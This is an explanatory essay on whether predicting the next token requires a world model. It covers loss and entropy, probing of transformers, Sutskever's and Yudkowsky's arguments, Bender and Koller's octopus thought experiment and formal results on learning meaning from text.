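# Does predicting the next token require a model of the world? The theoretical arguments

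## Next-token prediction and the meanings of "world model"

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers make one by running a neural network over a very large collection of documents and repeatedly adjusting its parameters so that it gives more probability to whatever comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT start out this way and then go through further training, which shapes how they respond to instructions. As early as 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how well people could guess the next letter of an English text from the letters before it.

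People disagree about what a network learns from this training. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token", a remark quoted by Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning have written that a system trained only on language will never come near human intelligence, and other critics attribute the models' success to "approximate retrieval" from memorised text. Melanie Mitchell describes both camps in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* and cites a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a text-only model could ever understand language in a non-trivial sense.

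People disagree about whether next-token prediction requires a world model partly because they hold different views about networks and partly because they mean different things by "world model". Telling the two apart takes a little information theory.

### Tokens and whole texts

The unit of prediction is the token, a chunk of text that may be a single character, part of a word or a whole word. According to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, a token is, as a rule of thumb, about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word, and the US Declaration of Independence contains 1,695 tokens. A word's token can depend on its position and capitalization, so "Red" at the start of a sentence, "Red" in the middle of one and lower-case "red" are three different tokens.

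Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. That sounds like a very local thing to do, but the chain rule of probability, which the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) takes as its starting point, turns these local predictions into a distribution over entire texts:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_m) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots P(x_m \mid x_1, \dots, x_{m-1})$$

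Suppose that after "The capital of France" a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "is", then 0.9 to "Paris", then 0.5 to a full stop. The continuation "is Paris." has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. The probability of a whole novel can be calculated the same way, so a model that got every next-token distribution right would also have the right distribution over novels. We can therefore conclude little from the word "just" in the claim that a model "just predicts the next token".

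### What the loss measures

Training reduces the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The training loss is the average over many tokens. Loss is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base 2. In the France example, the three losses are 0.22, 0.11 and 0.69 nats.

Let $p$ be the true distribution of the next token in some context and $q$ the model's. Three quantities matter:

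$$H(p) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{1}{p(x)} \qquad H(p,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{1}{q(x)} \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is how unpredictable the token is in itself. The cross-entropy $H(p,q)$ is the loss the model should expect. The KL divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the extra loss it pays for having the wrong distribution. Since $\log\frac{1}{q} = \log\frac{1}{p} + \log\frac{p}{q}$, averaging both sides under $p$ gives

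$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

or, loss equals entropy plus KL divergence. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) runs the same derivation for whole strings of tokenised text. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so the lowest possible loss belongs to the model with exactly the true probabilities.

Here is a small case. Only two tokens can come next, with true probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and a model predicts 0.6 and 0.4.

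- Entropy: 0.9 ln(1/0.9) + 0.1 ln(1/0.1) = 0.325 nats
- KL divergence: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226 nats
- Loss: 0.9 ln(1/0.6) + 0.1 ln(1/0.4) = 0.551 nats

No amount of training removes the 0.325. All that a better model can save is the 0.226.

For long texts, the analogue of entropy is the entropy rate, which *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) defines as the entropy of a text of a given length divided by that length. If the source has stable statistics, this value approaches the loss per token of a perfect predictor with unlimited context as the length grows.

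Nobody knows the true distribution of human text, so nobody can calculate how much of a measured loss is entropy and how much is KL divergence. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) makes this point and adds that finding out would require human judges. (It also calls the KL term "excess entropy", a phrase that other fields use for the information a process's past carries about its future.) Researchers can, however, bound the entropy from above. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) estimates it using the lowest loss among the models it compares, about 0.71 bits per byte of text. Because KL divergence can't be negative, the true entropy of that text should be no higher, apart from sampling error, but the method can't show how much lower it might be.

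The last measure needed is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another. Take a story set in a village, where the next token is either "candle" or "lamp". The probability of "candle" is 0.9 if the village has no electricity and 0.3 if it does, and the two kinds of village are equally common. A predictor that ignores electricity does best by always assigning "candle" a probability of 0.6, as the model in the example above does. Compared with a predictor that uses the fact, its average loss is 0.226 nats higher in villages without electricity and 0.184 nats higher in villages with it, or 0.205 nats higher overall. The mutual information between the electricity and the token is also 0.205 nats, since the token's entropy is 0.673 nats without the fact and 0.468 with it. In general, ignoring a fact raises a predictor's average loss by exactly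 the mutual information, provided that the earlier text would have settled the fact.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka finds that DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 are still structurally very similar to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information between positions, and a mask restricts it to the current position and earlier ones, so the model can't use the token it is predicting. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its result to the existing vector. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at each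 position into probabilities for the next token.

The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a shared channel that the components read from and write to. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) adds that, in a standard transformer, one layer or position can influence another only through this stream. Researchers therefore usually look there to find out what a network has computed about a text. Their standard tool is the linear probe, a linear map that they fit to read a chosen quantity, such as a city's latitude, from the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text).

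### Three claims about world models

Definitions of "world model" vary widely. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) says the term has no precise meaning, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, still calls it "surprisingly ambiguous". Zhu defines it as a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's "structure, state, or dynamics". Because of the "or", a list of which cities lie in which countries would qualify, and so would a physics engine. For language models, it helps to separate three claims.

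The weakest claim is that the model's outputs depend on the state of the world. Andreas's *Language Models as World Models* uses a story that goes back to Eugene Charniak's doctoral thesis. Janet wants to buy Jack a top. Penny tells her not to, because Jack already has one, and then says "He will...". A sensible continuation depends on the situation, in which Jack would end up with two tops and might want to return one. If a model's continuations change appropriately when the situation changes, the weak claim is true of it, at least for stories like this. One can test that without examining the network's internals.

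A stronger claim is that the state can be recovered from the model's activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) makes this precise by requiring a simple map, typically linear, from the activations to a simplified description of the world behind the input. The map must be simple because a complicated enough one could do the interesting computation itself. To rule out trivial cases, the paper calls the world model "learned" only if no equally simple map recovers the same description directly from the input, and "emergent" only if none recovers it from the output.

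The first of these conditions is harder to meet than it looks. Probes on Llama-2 recover the coordinates of places around the world, a result often taken as evidence of an internal map. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the analysis with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words it tends to occur with. The average of these vectors over a place's name accounted for 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in coordinates, compared with about 87 per cent for Llama-2-7B. Static vectors for the correctly identified Wikipedia entry accounted for 79 per cent. Most of the signal seems to be country membership, since predicting every place at the average position of its country accounts for 96 per cent. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every representation, including Llama-2's, did worse than guessing the average. These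 results show that a successful probe is weak evidence of an internal map, though, as Barenholtz notes, they don't show that the networks lack one.

Intervening on a network gives better evidence. Li and colleagues call a world model "causal" if changing it changes the output in the way the description predicts. Their example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when that neuron was fixed at zero and positive text when it was fixed at one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same kind of result for Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. When researchers edited its internal record of the board, its predicted moves shifted to match.

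The strongest claim is that the model holds both states and transition rules, and computes its predictions from them. In Zhu's notation, something inside the network corresponds to the state $s_t$, and something else corresponds to the rule $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ for how an action changes it. Mitchell cites a scale from Jacob Andreas that runs from a lookup table through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model with moving planets) to a full simulator. A map can show which planet is nearest the Sun, an orrery can also show where the planets will be tomorrow, and only a simulator can show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. The strongest claim requires at least an orrery. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) discusses a similar division, by Fei-Fei Li, into renderers, which produce observations, simulators, which carry states forward, and planners, which choose actions.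 A language model is a renderer of text, and the dispute is over whether it also contains a simulator.

Editing Othello-GPT's internal board shows that the network uses the board, but not that it applies a rule to get from one position to the next. It might instead work out each board afresh from the full list of moves. Li and colleagues leave transition rules to future work, and they note that the network also relies on brittle heuristics.

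### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that good prediction leads to a world model can be laid out like this:

1. The distribution of text depends on latent facts about the world, meaning facts that influence the text without appearing in it.
2. The best prediction of the next token varies with those facts.
3. Training brings a model close enough to the best prediction for ignorance of those facts to show in its loss.
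4. Whatever the model's predictions depend on has a representation inside the network.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. Match reports depend on who won.

Premise 2 doesn't automatically follow from it, because the predictor sees only the earlier text. If nothing so far bears on whether the village has electricity, the best prediction for "candle" is 0.6 in both kinds of village. If the text contains hints, the best prediction weights each possibility by its probability given the text (theorists call that set of probabilities a belief state). So the premise covers only facts that the past text gives some evidence about and that the future text still depends on.

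Premise 3 is a quantitative claim. If the electricity matters at one token in a million, ignoring it raises the loss by 0.205 nats at that token and by about 0.0000002 nats on average. It is far from obvious that training would remove so small a loss. But there are many rare facts, and the losses from ignoring them add up.

On one reading, premise 4 is nearly a tautology. A transformer computes its prediction from the final vector, so two contexts with different predictions must have different vectors. But that difference doesn't guarantee that a linear probe could find the fact, and still less that the network contains a rule for how the fact changes. The first three premises support the claim about outputs, but either of the stronger claims requires a much more demanding version of premise 4, and most of the disagreement is arguably about that version.

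People who say that prediction "requires" a world model can also mean different things by "requires". They may mean that, by information theory, no predictor can reach a given loss unless its outputs carry certain information. This is the strictest kind of requirement, but it applies to lookup tables too. Li and colleagues point out that a table of move sequences could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly, but that calling it a model of the game would be unhelpful. Such a table would be practical, since the game has fewer than a million possible move sequences.

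Or they may mean that limits on computation require it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table covering every context of just twenty tokens would need about $10^{94}$ entries, so any real language model has to use a more compact method. It may not have to track the state of the world, though, since methods that need less computation might predict almost as well.

Finally, they may mean only that training happens to produce a world model, even though other solutions exist. This claim is about particular networks and data, so it could hold for one architecture but not another. Theorems about ideal predictors can't establish it without experiments on trained networks.

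## Text as a projection of the world

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known version of the argument in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA. He said that a network learning to predict the next word learns "some representation of the process that produced the text" in order to compress statistical correlations "really well", though it may look as if it is learning only the correlations. The wording comes from Alan D. Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), and NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes nearly the same words. Sutskever called text "a projection of the world", and he thinks a network that predicts it learns about people, their hopes and motivations, and the situations they are in.

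A projection loses information, as the shadow of a chair does, but someone who sees many shadows of the same chair from different angles can work out most of its shape. Similarly, the internet holds a great many descriptions of the same world. Sutskever gives the example of a network that has processed only text but will still rate red as closer to orange than to blue, because visual information "slowly leaks in through text". This happens so slowly that a person, who hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime, also needs eyes, but a network that trains on trillions of words can learn more without them.

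To explain why better prediction should mean better understanding, Sutskever asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and is about to name the culprit. A reader who has followed the clues has a much better chance of predicting the next word, which is the culprit's name.

Suppose there are six suspects. A model that uses nothing from the plot gives each a probability of 1/6, and its loss on the culprit's name is 1.79 nats. Suppose also that in half of all such novels the culprit is the character who seemed least suspicious. A model that uses only this pattern gives that character 0.5 and the others 0.1 each, which lowers its average loss to 1.50. A model that gives one suspect 0.9 and the others 0.02 each, and is right nine times in ten, has an average loss of 0.49. The genre pattern therefore helps a little,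 but most of the improvement requires using the clues.

That supports Sutskever's argument, but it shows only that reasoning from clues can improve the prediction of some tokens, not that any actual network does this. For a famous novel, a network might have memorised the ending from plot summaries. The name is also only one word in the book, so the full 1.3-nat reduction in loss averages just 0.000013 nats per token over 100,000 tokens.

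Later the same year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutskever that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. Sutskever disagreed, arguing that predicting people well means working out the thoughts, feelings and ideas that produce their behaviour. A model that had done this could guess what a person of much greater insight and ability would do, even if no such person exists. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

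This last step is weaker than the rest. The imaginary genius wrote none of the training data, so the training loss doesn't measure how well the model predicts such a person. When a phrase like "the wisest person in the world replied" occurs in a document, an ordinary author usually wrote what follows, so the best prediction is what that author would think a wise person would say.

*How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024), a blog post about the Patel interview, objects to an earlier step, Sutskever's claim that good prediction means understanding the reality that led to the text. The post argues that text comes from people thinking about the world, so its patterns reflect how people conceive of things, and a model trained on them can at best approximate the human picture. Sutskever's wording is closer to this in Patel's second interview, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), where he described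 training text as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". But the objection is too strong if it means that text depends only on people's ideas. When someone copies a thermometer reading into a weather report, the number depends on the weather, whatever that person believes about weather.

### When predicting is harder than writing

Patel makes the common suggestion that a model that learns to predict text written by people shouldn't become any smarter than they are. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* sets out to refute this. The most widely discussed reply is *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), who has long written about the dangers of AI. He uses a series of cases to argue that the difficulty of predicting all the text on the internet is not capped at the level of the smartest person who wrote any of it.

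A web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors, as in the line "8633, 89, 97". The writer chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which takes a few seconds. A predictor sees 8633 first and has to find the factors. Nearly all the difficulty is in finding the first factor, since dividing 8633 by 89 gives 97. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them easily, but recovering them from their product is the problem whose difficulty keeps RSA encryption secure.

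Hashes are another example. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, and cryptographers design it so that computing the string is easy but recovering the text from it is practically impossible. Anyone can produce a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from, but a predictor would have to break the hash function to work out the text from the hash.

In both cases the writer computes in one direction and writes the results in the opposite order. The writer can also pick any primes and produce an equally realistic list, but the predictor has to name the primes that this writer picked. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting a particular text generally takes more intelligence than generating a realistic one.

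That needs a small qualification, because a perfect predictor is also a perfect generator: by the chain rule, sampling from its predictions one token at a time gives realistic text. The reverse also holds for a generator that can continue any text realistically. Given somebody else's 600-digit product, it too would have to find the factors. So the asymmetry is really between writing from a blank page and continuing from wherever someone else has got to. (It has an exact version for processes with hidden states, which comes up later.)

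The results section of a scientific paper is hard to predict for another reason. It reports what happened in an experiment, not the result of a calculation, and the predictor has only the introduction and methods to go on. Even an ideal predictor couldn't be sure of the numbers, but it would give the best probabilities that the earlier text allows. A model that knew more pharmacology than the researchers running a drug trial would have a lower loss on their findings than they would have had beforehand. Knowledge of the drug itself lowers the loss here, which bears on the complaint that text reflects only human conceptions.

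Yudkowsky next considers human error. He says a model learns to predict mistakes rather than to make them, and that an actress who can guess exactly which mistakes someone will make isn't as error-prone as the person she plays. Suppose a writer gives 7 × 8 as 54 one time in ten and otherwise gets it right. A model that has learned only this rate gives "54" a probability of 0.1, and its average loss is 0.325 nats. Suppose also that the writer is in a hurry a fifth of the time, gets half of those answers wrong, and makes no errors otherwise. A model that can infer from earlier typos whether the writer is hurrying can reduce its average loss to 0.139 nats. To do so, it needs the right answer, the usual wrong answer and an estimate of the writer's state, none of which the writer needs to make the mistake.

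Yudkowsky concludes that it is "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. He adds that it would be surprising if models solved such a different task by thinking as humans do. The pseudonymous writer janus had already made a more general claim in the essay *Simulators*, quoted in a comment on *GPTs are predictors not imitators*. Janus argues that the limit on what a model can learn from a dataset of texts is "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", rather than the ability of the most capable author. Janus adds that extracting this knowledge may not be easy.

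### From the ideal predictor to a trained one

An ideal predictor would be able to factor enormous numbers, but that doesn't mean a trained network can. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't be able to do it when the prime factors are of any significant size. Likewise, the fact that an ideal predictor would understand people or physics doesn't by itself show that a trained network does.

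In the comments on *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit agreed that predicting text doesn't cap a model at human level, but he thought parts of the argument for this were invalid. He argued that brains and language models both have a limited amount of computation to spread over a great many predictions, a problem he calls "cognitive economy". Knowing what a loss function would reward therefore "tells you very little about what the system will do". For example, some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and the reward for success is huge, but the reward is no evidence that they can do it.

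Kulveit applied this to human error by separating random mistakes from systematic ones. Predicting somebody's random mistakes would be like predicting the lottery. In the multiplication example, they account for the 0.139 nats that remain after the model has allowed for hurry. He thinks the simplest way to predict systematic mistakes is often to emulate the process that led to them. So cognitive economy doesn't always count against Sutskever's argument, because a model with limited resources may do best by copying a process if the process is regular and copying it takes fairly little computation.

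He also denied that one can rank minds by the difficulty of their tasks. One task of the human brain is to predict its sensory input. Doing that perfectly would require understanding more or less everything in the observable universe, yet people face this task every day without becoming omniscient. Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws a more hopeful lesson from the same comparison. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain organises itself into a world model by constantly predicting what it will sense next. If the theory is right, brains show that training on prediction can produce a world model, but not that it must do so in a transformer trained on text.

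Yudkowsky replied that he had been answering people who think that learning to imitate human text can't produce abilities humans lack. He added that being an actual human isn't enough to solve the model's task. In a later comment thread on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, another commenter agreed with Kulveit that the minimum of a loss function is a poor guide to the loss a particular system can reach, but thought this beside the point because the post was about the direction of the incentive. Once a model reaches roughly human ability, becoming more capable still lowers its loss, so training keeps pushing it to improve. Yudkowsky affirmed a different comment's reading as the one he intended. On that reading, the task is harder than matching human performance on it, as is true of practically all tasks, and an AI system optimised on such a task needn't end up only as competent as a human.

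The claim is true on either reading and refutes the idea of a ceiling, but it doesn't show that a trained network has a world model. An incentive matters only if training can follow it, and hashes are an example of an incentive that training can't follow.

Hash inversion is the clearest example of how much an ideal predictor would need, but a real model can do without it with very little increase in average loss. Suppose that the text behind each hash is eight random lower-case letters. A model that doesn't try to invert the hash can still learn that eight letters will follow, and its loss is 26 nats on each pair. If there is one such pair in every ten million tokens, this adds 0.0000026 nats per token to its average loss. The model also can't easily improve gradually, because half an inversion algorithm predicts the letters no better than none. A comment on *GPTs are predictors not imitators*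 argues that a model might memorise very hard sequences that recur in its training data, but that learning the many easier ones would reduce its loss more. Another comment reports that GPT, when asked for the hash of a word, gave a string with the right length and kind of characters that was otherwise nonsense. The model had learned what hashes look like but not how to compute them.

*Implications of predicting the next token* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, mentions Base64, a way of writing data in ordinary characters. The internet has many examples of Base64 followed by the decoded text, so, as with hashes, the gibberish comes before its meaning. But Base64 works in small blocks. The word "cat" becomes "Y2F0" and "Cat" becomes "Q2F0", so a model that has learned part of the code already predicts better than one that has learned none, and large models do learn to decode it. Learning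 to decode would improve prediction in both cases, but partial progress helps only with Base64.

Much of what Sutskever has in mind is probably more like Base64 than a hash. A model can understand a character's motives a little, and that will help it predict the next word a little better. But this is a guess about how the world shows up in text, and the informal argument doesn't prove it.

The essay itself makes the argument in nearly its boldest form, saying that to predict the next token is "to understand, in full generality". For example, it says a model should know the layout of a writer's keyboard, because one typo then helps to predict the next. It also argues that, as more text by language models appears online, new models are rewarded for modeling themselves, since systems like them helped produce the text. These are claims about what the task rewards. The essay is more careful about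 how a model does the task, and supposes that it often uses proxies, such as following the scene and working out what word its logic implies. It also points out that the model sometimes lacks the information it needs. If a story last mentioned a character's name before the start of the model's context window, the best the model can do is a well-calibrated guess.

Conclusions about trained predictors are safer if they rest on the loss a model has actually reached rather than on an ideal predictor. One could show that no predictor lacking some piece of knowledge could reach that loss. Suppose someone tests a model on several hundred new detective novels, and its average loss on the culprit's name is 0.49 nats, when the habits of the genre alone would give 1.50. Then the model must be using the clues somehow, even if imperfectly. That would establish premise 3 for this kind of fact. We would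 learn much less about how the model represents the suspects internally, which is the subject of premise 4.

In 2025 Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and that a fifteen-year-old knows far less than a model but somehow knows it more deeply. He also said that it is very hard to understand how a model relies on its training text. This is slightly at odds with his 2023 claim. A network that had recovered the process behind the text should handle new situations well, since much the same process produces them. Poor generalisation is therefore some evidence that the network has only partly recovered that process. Sutskever didn't draw that conclusion. He was also talking about models that had undergone reinforcement learning after training on text, and he suspects that this second stage makes them too narrow.

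## What text alone can and cannot determine about the world

The distribution of text depends on some of the latent facts about the world, as premise 1 requires, but not all of them. If two worlds would produce the same distribution of text, a predictor can't determine which one its text comes from, however much text it has.

In a hypothetical harbour, the keeper writes one of two entries in a log each night, either "The lamp is blick. The boats stay in." or "The lamp is dorn. The boats go out." In one world, "blick" means red and "dorn" means green. In another, both the signals and the meanings of the words are swapped, so the lamp is green when the boats stay in, and the keeper calls it "blick". In both worlds, three nights in ten are blick, and they tend to come in runs because storms do, so the two logs have identical statistics. The mutual information between the log and the colour that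 "blick" names is zero, so knowing the colour would not improve a predictor's accuracy.

A good predictor of this log would still learn that the lamp is never both blick and dorn, that the boats stay in on blick nights, and that one blick night makes another more likely. These relations stay the same after the swap, but reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for, changes.

The swap is harder to arrange in English. If people exchanged only the meanings of "red" and "green", they would start writing that grass is red, and a predictor's loss would go up. To keep the text the same, grass and blood would have to change colour too, and then "wavelength" in physics textbooks would have to mean something else. More text rules out more of these alternatives, but a swap that reinterprets every word at once can still leave all the text unchanged. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025),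 in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the syntax of English but a wildly different interpretation. They argue that if all the statistics stayed the same, a model trained on English* would plausibly end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English.

Text can also fail to distinguish two worlds because its writers relied on faulty measurements. Suppose every thermometer in a town reads two degrees too high and nobody notices. The town's weather reports will match those of a town that really is two degrees warmer. Reports of frost might reveal the error, but without such evidence a predictor can learn only the thermometer readings, not the actual temperatures.

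### The octopus argument

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known argument that text alone isn't enough to learn meaning. It defines meaning as the relation between an expression and a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across about something outside language. It argues that a system with access only to the form of language can't learn this relation.

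In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it predicts B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself, and it handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can pass for B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because B often replied like that to similar messages. But when a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no idea what to suggest. GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it A's question.

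The octopus story contains two claims. The first is that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from several objects, which the harbour log supports. The second is that its replies would eventually go wrong, which is a claim about prediction and much less secure. The octopus fails partly because A and B had never discussed anything like bears and weapons, whereas the internet has plenty of text about both. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text is irrelevant because people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But a predictor that has learned how bears, sticks and weapons are related could respond to a new combination of them without having memorised it.

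Today's assistants can answer questions like A's sensibly, but this is only limited evidence of what a model can learn from text alone. As Cheng and Cotterell note in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026), the most capable models no longer train only on text.

Bender and Koller also imagine a system trained on English text and a large collection of photographs with no captions. They think it couldn't answer questions about what a photograph shows. The harbour example suggests that this is too strong. Suppose a predictor of the log also gets unordered photographs of the lamp from many nights. If about three in ten show a red lamp, "blick" probably means red. This works because the two colours differ in frequency. If each appeared on half the nights, the photographs wouldn't help. So a system that knows how words relate to each other can sometimes work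 out what they refer to once it has a second source of information, even an unlabelled one.

Bender and Koller themselves worry about a similar possibility. Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. If these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, Bender and Koller say, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

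### Meaning without contact

One reply to the octopus argument is that meaning doesn't need reference. Piantadosi and Hill take this view, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. People learn the word "quark" without seeing one, and text can supply the relations that give such words their meaning. This is more convincing for "prime number" than for "blick". Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to it even for the word "and". A model might follow the logical rules for "and" perfectly, but an electrical circuit with two inputs can follow the same pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't make the model's use of "and" about propositions.

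Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), argue that a speaker's words can refer to something the speaker has had no contact with. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She had never heard of Peano before, and her only belief about him is false, because Gödel proved incompleteness. But when she repeats the claim, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. Language models get their words from the same community, so by this argument their words could refer too.

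Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must also intend to use the name as others do. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who pointed out that someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor. They think language models can't have such intentions, partly because "bat" gets the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. That is true only of the vector that enters a transformer's first layer, before attention adds information from the surrounding words.

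This dispute matters less than it might seem to the question of what prediction requires. A model trained on English and one trained on English* would have the same weights, so any difference in what their words refer to would come from their history, not their networks. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right about reference, a model trained on the harbour log still could not recognise a blick lamp.

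### What a learner can get from assertions

Bender and Koller also apply their argument to programming. They say that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub shouldn't be able to execute a program if it has never observed one run. They accept that the tests programmers write could help, because these contain assertions about what the code should produce, but say that someone would have to build the learner to recognise and interpret them.

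In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much even an ideal learner could learn from assertions. The learner can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context (an assertion query), and they assume the answer is always correct. Using finitely many queries, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't make queries, must then use these representations to decide whether any two expressions are equal in any context where both are valid. If the second program never makes a mistake, the learner has emulated the language's meaning.

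Emulation is always possible if each expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as in simple arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, checks whether each one equals the expression, and uses the position of the first match as the expression's representation. The first match for both "2+6" and "5+3" is "8", so the learner gives them the same representation without needing to know what eight is.

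It may be impossible to learn what an expression means from text alone when its value depends on context. Suppose each program in a family checks whether a number *n* is less than a fixed number *M* and prints the answer. The learner doesn't know *M*, which may be infinite. If *M* is infinite, the check is equivalent to "True" in every program. If the learner has tried values of *n* up to 1,000 and the check was true every time, *M* could be infinite, or it could be 1,001, in which case the check will fail at *n* = 1,001. The same uncertainty remains however many more values the learner tries, so no learner can get every case right.

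This is a real impossibility result, but its standard is very strict, because the learner must be right about numbers of any size, with no errors. If *n* were limited, the learner could find the cut-off by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty queries for numbers up to a million. The difficulty also isn't specific to text, since someone who could run these programs, but only finitely many of them, would be equally stuck. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold there.

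### Reading entailment from probabilities

A learner that has only ordinary text can't ask anyone questions, but what people mean affects what they write. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) use this to recover entailment in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. A sentence *x* entails a sentence *y* if *y* is true in every possible world where *x* is true. For example, "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat".

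They begin with speakers who choose with equal probability among the sentences they believe and the option to stop. Suppose John has either one cat or two, with equal probability, and the only sentences are "John has a cat" and "John has two cats". A speaker who knows he has two can say either sentence or stop, each with probability 1/3. A speaker who knows he has one can only say "John has a cat" or stop, each with probability 1/2. The text "John has two cats. John has a cat." then has a probability of 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18, and so does "John has two cats" said twice. "John has a cat. John has two cats." also has a probability of 1/18, but "John has a cat" said twice has a probability of 13/72. For speakers like this, *x* entails *y* exactly when saying *y* after *x* is as likely as saying *x* again.

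Real people don't choose true sentences at random. The main theorem therefore assumes cooperative speakers, of the kind described by the philosopher Paul Grice, who try to be informative without wasting words. After *x*, a speaker with beliefs *w* says *y* with probability

$$p(y \mid x, w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, I(y \mid x; w) - c(y)\big)$$

Here $I$ is the information that *y* adds for a listener who has already taken in *x*, $c(y)$ is the cost of saying *y*, and $\alpha$ sets how much information matters to the speaker. If *x* entails *y*, then *y* adds nothing after *x*, so $I$ is zero. Stopping adds nothing either. How often speakers say *y*, compared with how often they stop, therefore depends only on the two costs. The same is true after they have said *y* once and might repeat it. So if *x* entails *y*,

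$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{stop})} = \frac{e^{-c(y)}}{e^{-c(\text{stop})}} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{stop})}$$

Comparing the first ratio with the last cancels the costs, which nobody can observe directly. If speakers stop twenty times as often as they add "John has a cat" after "John has two cats", then after saying "John has a cat" once, they should also stop twenty times as often as they repeat it. The entailment test subtracts the logarithm of the last ratio from the logarithm of the first. A score of zero indicates entailment, but according to a later erratum, a sentence that nearly contradicts *x* can also score zero.

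The theorem concerns an ideal predictor, and training does little to make a real one learn the necessary probabilities. People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row, so a model can be badly wrong about $p(yy)$ with almost no effect on its loss. Counting sentences isn't practical either, since Merrill and colleagues estimate that it would require about $10^{10}$ training sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the amount in GPT-3's training data, and $10^{17}$ for ten-word ones. The test did work better than chance on simple models trained on artificial text from simulated cooperative speakers.

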